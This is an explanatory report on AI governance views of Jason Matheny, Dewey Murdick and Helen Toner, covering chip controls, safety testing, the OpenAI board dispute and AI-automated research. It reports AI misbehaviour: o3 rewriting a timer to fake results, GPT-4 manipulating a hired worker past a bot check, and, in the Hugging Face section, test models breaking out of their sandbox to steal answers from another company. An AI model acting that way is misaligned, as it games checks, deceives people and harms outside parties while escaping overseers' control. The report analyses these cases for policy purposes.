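In *Artificial Intelligence*, the written version of the April testimony, Matheny (2023) therefore proposed combining chip controls with other measures. The government would restrict leading-edge chips and chipmaking equipment but license harmless uses of chips that it could slow down remotely. It would then keep some leverage after a sale, which Khan had hoped to get from continued trade. Cloud companies with defense contracts would have to verify customers' identities before training large models for them, and AI developers with such contracts would have to meet strong security requirements.

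He also wanted companies to report large projects under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. He suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips in a computing cluster, 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations in a training run, or 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All three measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from a smaller model, so more of the dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold.

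One of Matheny's April proposals was more aggressive. He called existing models very brittle and said the United States should think about ways to slow progress elsewhere. His examples were adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model fail; data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data; and model inversion, which extracts information about that data. He described these as tricks others were already using against the United States. But sabotage could make a rival's systems less reliable in a crisis, and accidents with advanced technology were one of the dangers Open Philanthropy had hoped to reduce by funding CSET.

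Two months later, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told the House science committee that safety and competition could support each other. He said a major accident could destroy the American lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Government safety standards had helped American aircraft, cars and medicines win customers' trust, and he thought they could do the same for AI. This is his answer to the fear that companies or countries will cut corners to get ahead.

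The comparison works best when the buyer is also the person at risk, like an airline passenger, who has a reason to prefer a safe plane. The victims of a biological attack might never have used the model that helped the attacker, so a developer could neglect that risk without losing customers. Besides relying on the market, Matheny asked for risk assessments before developers train models and, before they release them, for safety evaluations and red-team tests, in which experts deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm.

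Matheny later wrote a paper on AI threats with Eric Schmidt, Tino Cuéllar and a fourth author. In remarks published by the Hoover Institution, the fourth author said the government needs secret research into the worst things adversaries could do with frontier AI so that it can prepare countermeasures, and compared this to developing a virus to make a vaccine. Such a program would need the security that Matheny found lacking in private laboratories, because its results would be worth stealing.

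### Acting without a forecast

Matheny takes the possibility of human extinction seriously. In the interview with Schneider and Hauser, he called it "pretty stunning" that so many leading AI researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. He added that they disagreed much more about when and how extinction might happen, whether through cyber weapons, biological weapons, disinformation, or AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

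Schneider objected that Matheny, of all people, should not defer to experts, since he had overseen forecasting tournaments in which ordinary people did well. Matheny replied that the tournaments had shown that the average of many people's judgments beats the deliberations of a group of recognized experts, not that expertise is worthless. This only partly answers the objection. Unlike tournament forecasters, people who sign a statement give no probabilities that can later be checked against events, and they are not a random sample of their field.

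Matheny's better argument is for policies that would help across many possible futures, which does not require a precise forecast. RAND studies this approach, which it calls decision-making under deep uncertainty. His examples were safety testing, safety research, laboratory security, and caution about open-sourcing models, which a developer cannot take back after release.

These policies can still have drawbacks. Clement Delangue, who runs the open-model host Hugging Face, told the House science committee in June 2023 that secrecy slows the United States more than China. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, so American caution alone could no longer keep strong models from circulating.

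Matheny is still hopeful. A friend calls him an "apocaloptimist", which Matheny told RAND means someone who believes humanity is on a very good path if it can avoid threats to its existence.

### Murdick's demand for evidence

Murdick has written more about how experts and governments make decisions than about particular disasters. In a November 2022 opinion piece for *Nature*, quoted in CSET's announcement *How Scientists Can Inform Policy Decisions*, he complained that experts who win an audience with policymakers tend to present their latest results. He said they should explain the "so what": why the issue matters and deserves attention ahead of others.

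His example was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put billions of dollars into the semiconductor industry. Researchers had found weaknesses in its supply chain decades earlier, but in his view the government acted only after analysts, including a few at CSET, connected them to national and economic security. That may be good advice for getting the government's attention, but connecting a policy to security, however persuasively, doesn't prove that it will work.

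In his testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) described three goals: faster innovation, slower progress by adversaries, and safe products for consumers. These goals can conflict. Export controls might discourage American companies from developing the best chips, and a race to innovate might lead them to neglect security. Murdick wanted the government to measure whether controls were cutting off adversaries' access, whether they were hurting American competitiveness, and whether they were producing workarounds, but he said it had no comprehensive way to do this.

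His "worst-case scenario" was about trust. People might rely on an AI system when they should not, like a driver who follows GPS directions into a lake, or ignore one that could help them. A system might also manipulate them to achieve some goal. As a possible early sign of manipulation, he cited OpenAI's GPT-4, which had persuaded a worker hired online to solve a test meant to keep out bots. He proposed training, good design and wider public knowledge of AI as remedies.

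He also asked for records of the harm AI causes, independent audits, and scrutiny of the data and models behind important decisions such as criminal sentencing. He criticized software companies for releasing products without thorough testing and using license agreements to escape responsibility. He was open to a new oversight agency but first wanted to know what it would cost, what powers it would have, and how to stop large companies from capturing it.

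He said that deploying large language models did not appear to be a high priority for China, because they might produce politically sensitive text. He gave this as one reason not to let fear of China deter American oversight of AI. That reason no longer holds, because Chinese companies have since released many of the best open-weight models.

### The two men at one hearing

Matheny and Murdick testified together on June 22, 2023. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that they agreed on a considerable amount. Both supported red-team testing. When a member asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks, Matheny said the country was not yet ready for them, and Murdick agreed that the issue was a priority. Matheny's view of cyber weapons was less one-sided than his argument about biology, because he said AI could also strengthen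 cyber defenses and wanted research that would give defenders the advantage.

They differed more on when the government should step in. The committee's chairman asked Matheny whether agencies should regulate particular uses of AI or restrict its development more broadly. Matheny answered that for the most worrying risks of large models, people may not know enough in advance to specify which uses to regulate. He wanted tests before training or release, and saw federal contracts with cloud companies as a way to require them. Murdick placed more emphasis on learning from experience. He compared competition with China to a wrestling match, in which each side must keep adjusting to the other's moves.

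Murdick gave no view on catastrophic risk that day, in his written testimony or his answers, which doesn't mean he dismissed it. The incident reports he proposed are useful for harms that happen often and leave time for correction, such as bad medical advice or unfair sentencing software, but they would come too late for a pandemic. Matheny's approach is meant to prevent the first disaster, but it requires officials to choose thresholds and tests before they know which models are dangerous. They would need the kind of monitoring Murdick proposed to find out whether they had chosen well.

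## Helen Toner on governing AI under uncertainty

Like Matheny, Toner wants governments to act before anyone has a reliable forecast. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that she did not know how long society has to prepare for AI smarter than humans, or how hard such AI will be to control. She therefore favors measures that help with today's problems and that the government can tighten as it learns more.

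### How AI systems fail

Toner's early work at CSET dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. In *AI Accidents*, a 2021 policy brief, she and her colleague Zachary Arnold warned that malfunctions would do more damage as these systems spread. She and the researcher Tim Rudner also wrote *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series for nonspecialists. They described three main sources of failure. CSET published the fifth installment in June 2024.

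A system may lack robustness, meaning it stops working properly when conditions change. For instance, a self-driving car trained only in clear weather might not recognize a pedestrian in heavy snow.

A system may also have a badly specified goal, so it does what its designers measured rather than what they wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from METR, which tests AI models. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model instead rewrote the timer so that it always showed a fast result.

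The third problem is a lack of interpretability, meaning that nobody can inspect how a system reaches its answers. For example, if doctors cannot find out why a hospital's model labeled a scan as cancerous, they cannot tell whether it detected a tumor or a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images.

### Costly signals and the OpenAI board

Outsiders also find it hard to judge what an AI company intends. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI. A costly signal is a statement or act that shows intent credibly because breaking or faking it would cost the sender something. They described four types:

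- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as the price of a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to keep accounting for how its data centers use AI chips.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. One example is investing in models that are easier to interpret.

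The paper compared OpenAI and Anthropic and favored Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but the paper argued that the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed that signal. ChatGPT's success led competitors to hurry, and Google created a faster route through its internal reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper counted this delay as an installment cost. The delay was an imperfect signal, though, because outsiders could not see how much of it was due to caution and how much to business reasons.

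Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that the paper was harmful while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. She defended it as academic work. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner gave up her seat.

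In a TED podcast in May 2024, Toner said the directors had been discussing Altman's removal before the dispute over the paper. She said he had withheld information from them for years. According to her, they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, he did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he gave them inaccurate information about safety processes. She also accused him of misleading other directors to try to push her off the board.

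Bret Taylor, who chaired the later board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development, and concluded that his conduct did not require it. Toner and the lawyers agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed her examples.

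### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner accepts that AI could soon help someone hack a power grid or engineer a virus, the danger Matheny has stressed. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she rejected one common answer, keeping models that can do this out of dangerous hands indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing so by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. Schmidt was one of CSET's donors in 2025.

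Her argument depends on the fact that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper once a developer has reached it. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A policy that targets the frontier requires monitoring only a few large projects, but one that targets a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, requires monitoring more people every year.

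She compares this to a world in which bomb makers need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly notes that controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a physical bottleneck.

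Toner would instead use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged governments to reduce the harm from capabilities that spread. Toner adds a deadline, which is the point when a capability becomes widely available. Her examples of what to do before then include training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting new AI tools into widely used security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

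She still thinks some restrictions are useful. Delaying the open release of a new capability lengthens the buffer, and better forecasts let people start preparing earlier. Chip controls can limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of processors, though they cannot stop someone from running eight in a basement.

Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company announced on April 7 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so they could strengthen their defenses first.

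That gave defenders roughly three to seven months, depending on how far open-weight models trailed. If they trailed by three months, which was the overall lag in early December 2026, they would have caught up in early July. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, which would put the date between early October and early November.

Attacks did increase around then. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September. Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicit access to commercial ones. Those buyers didn't need to wait for open-weight models to catch up, so defenders have less time than the lag suggests.

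The British agency also thought the methods were familiar and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks. That supports Toner's emphasis on defense, but it also shows how hard adaptation is, since many organizations had not adopted existing precautions. A few months is enough time to fix flaws in widely used software, but not to rebuild the security of a power grid or develop the universal flu vaccine on her list.

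Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if the buffer is too short or several threats arrive together. She is also less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control, because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

### When AI does the research

The buffer could shrink further if AI speeds up its own development. CSET held a workshop on AI R&D automation in July 2025 to examine that possibility. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the day and a half of discussion among people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The co-organizers included Khan, the main author of CSET's case for chip controls, who had since moved to the Institute for Progress. Participants came from both sides of the debate, including Thomas Larsen,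 who had co-written a well-known forecast of explosive progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who had co-written an essay treating AI as a normal technology.

They agreed that frontier companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. One researcher said that AI could do some well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. There was also broad agreement that a runaway acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it, but not on how likely it was. Toner and colleagues described four ways in which automation could develop:

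- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. The gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the work, but each advance takes so much more effort that progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the remaining ones hold everything back.
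- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI did 80 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the laboratories. Some thought an AI able to do AI research would be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. That delay would give governments time to respond.

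New evidence may not settle these disputes, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. Someone who expects slow progress can treat a rapidly automated task as an unusually easy one, and someone who expects an explosion can treat a failure as a software problem that developers will soon fix.

The workshop still produced a list of things to measure, six of which Toner and colleagues rated as especially valuable. They thought three would be fairly easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of improvement in training methods, and researchers' own impressions. The other three were AI's ability to do "messy" tasks without clear instructions, its ability to learn on the job, and the size and difficulty of the work companies hand over to it. They knew of no benchmark for AI's ability to come up with research ideas or set research strategy, which would probably be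 the last work to be automated.

Companies disclosed more as 2026 went on. Fudan University summarized a report in which Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May, up from single digits before early 2025. This large increase was in coding, which the workshop had already identified as one of the areas where AI helped most, and the figure does not cover who chose the experiments.

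In November OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text. METR calculated from it that improvement had been about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. The workshop had asked for this kind of measurement, and the result is evidence against the view that progress was already leveling off. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from human researchers or extra compute, so it does not rule out a later bottleneck.

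Many insiders think full automation is close. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the U.S. government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Insiders' impressions are useful evidence, although Toner and colleagues had warned that such impressions sometimes mislead.

### What Toner asked Congress to do

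Toner's proposals have changed with the subject of each hearing, but she has asked for more transparency every time.

| Occasion | Transparency | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, September 2024 | Mandatory disclosure, independent audits, whistleblower protection | No specific proposals |
| House, May 2025 | Existing powers or new laws to give the government a view of frontier systems | Shared threat intelligence, secure data centers, closer vetting of staff |
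| Senate, April 2026 | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and wider use of existing powers | Much the same, plus investigation of Chinese efforts to copy American models |

In 2024 she also asked Congress to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. She left this out of her recommendations at two later hearings, perhaps because both were about the theft of American technology.

At the May 2025 hearing, Toner argued that security and transparency need not conflict. Companies should protect their models, algorithms, training data and chip designs. The public or the government needs different information, such as test results, the goals developers train models to pursue, and how companies use AI internally. Where the two kinds of information overlap, companies could report through secure government channels or let auditors work inside their offices under confidentiality agreements.

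Others at that hearing were skeptical. In the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), UCLA professor John Villasenor warned that a government database of companies' security measures would become a target list for spies. Darrell Issa, who chaired the hearing, said that a protective order is only a promise. Villasenor's objection applies more strongly to Toner's request for information on security practices than to publishing test results, which would not help a thief break in.

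By April 2026 attention had turned to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. She called the evidence of copying strong but said nobody outside the companies knew how much the copying helped. Distillation can replace some training steps but cannot reproduce a whole model. She advised against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could burden legitimate customers or take resources from more serious threats.

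CNAS (2026), the think tank that had published Danzig's report, was more alarmed. It argued that Chinese companies keep the gains from every generation of models they distill, just as AI may be about to accelerate its own development. The two positions differ mainly on how much distillation matters. If distillation lets Chinese companies catch up faster, and they release the resulting models with open weights, it also shortens Toner's adaptation buffer.

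### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible.

In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, an op-ed for Fortune, Toner (2026) described how OpenAI had given two models, one of them unreleased, a set of hard cybersecurity problems. The models found that they could get a high score by stealing the answers. They broke out of their test environment, entered Hugging Face's databases and took thousands of actions over several days. This was the same kind of failure as when o3 rewrote a timer, but this time the victim was another company.

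By then the White House was in effect requiring companies to test their most advanced models before releasing them. Toner pointed out that this would not have covered the attack, since one of the models had not been released. No federal or state policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to tell anyone. She proposed running the existing tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company. Over the longer term, she suggested borrowing from finance, where regulators work inside the offices of major banks.

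Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) noted that researchers had turned off the models' safety guardrails for the test. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's public products behave, but it is good evidence for Toner's narrower point, because companies remove guardrails during internal work and rules about releases do not cover that work. Quarterly tests would need a secure environment, however, since this attack began during a test.

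### Too early or too weak

AI companies often say that regulation is premature because the science of AI safety is young. Toner replied in 2024 that they had built and sold more capable systems anyway. Villasenor objects for different reasons. He rejects the premise that AI threatens humanity's existence, thinks existing law already covers many harms, and expects rivals to gain if the United States slows down.

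Toner told the Senate in 2024 that China was far from overtaking the United States. Chinese developers have since come within months of the best American models, so a rule that caused a long delay would now erase more of the American lead. Requiring disclosure should cause little delay, but some people at CSET's workshop feared that legal mandates would give companies' lawyers more control and reduce what the companies now share informally.

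Rules can also favor incumbents, since a large company can afford an audit more easily than a start-up can. Toner limits this problem by aiming most of her proposals at frontier companies. Her request for antitrust guidance could worsen it, because the guidance would let the leading companies cooperate on security, and officials would have to keep that cooperation from hurting smaller rivals. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly argues that restricted releases like Anthropic's could concentrate power while leaving weak computer systems unrepaired.

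Toner's proposals may be too modest for people who share her fears. She has told Congress that advanced AI could escape human control, and some experts she cites think this could lead to extinction. Transparency can warn officials of this danger but cannot stop it. Toner and her colleagues acknowledged this limit in *When AI Builds AI*, writing that managing the most extreme scenarios would require further policy work. In 2024, Toner proposed that Congress prepare stronger oversight to introduce as AI advanced, building on companies' pledges to add safeguards when their models reach specified levels of danger.

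OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 over safety concerns. Toner called this a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said that pacing the frontier means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, rather than setting a fixed delay. Her own experience suggests that companies will often have to be forced to meet them. She told the Senate that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".
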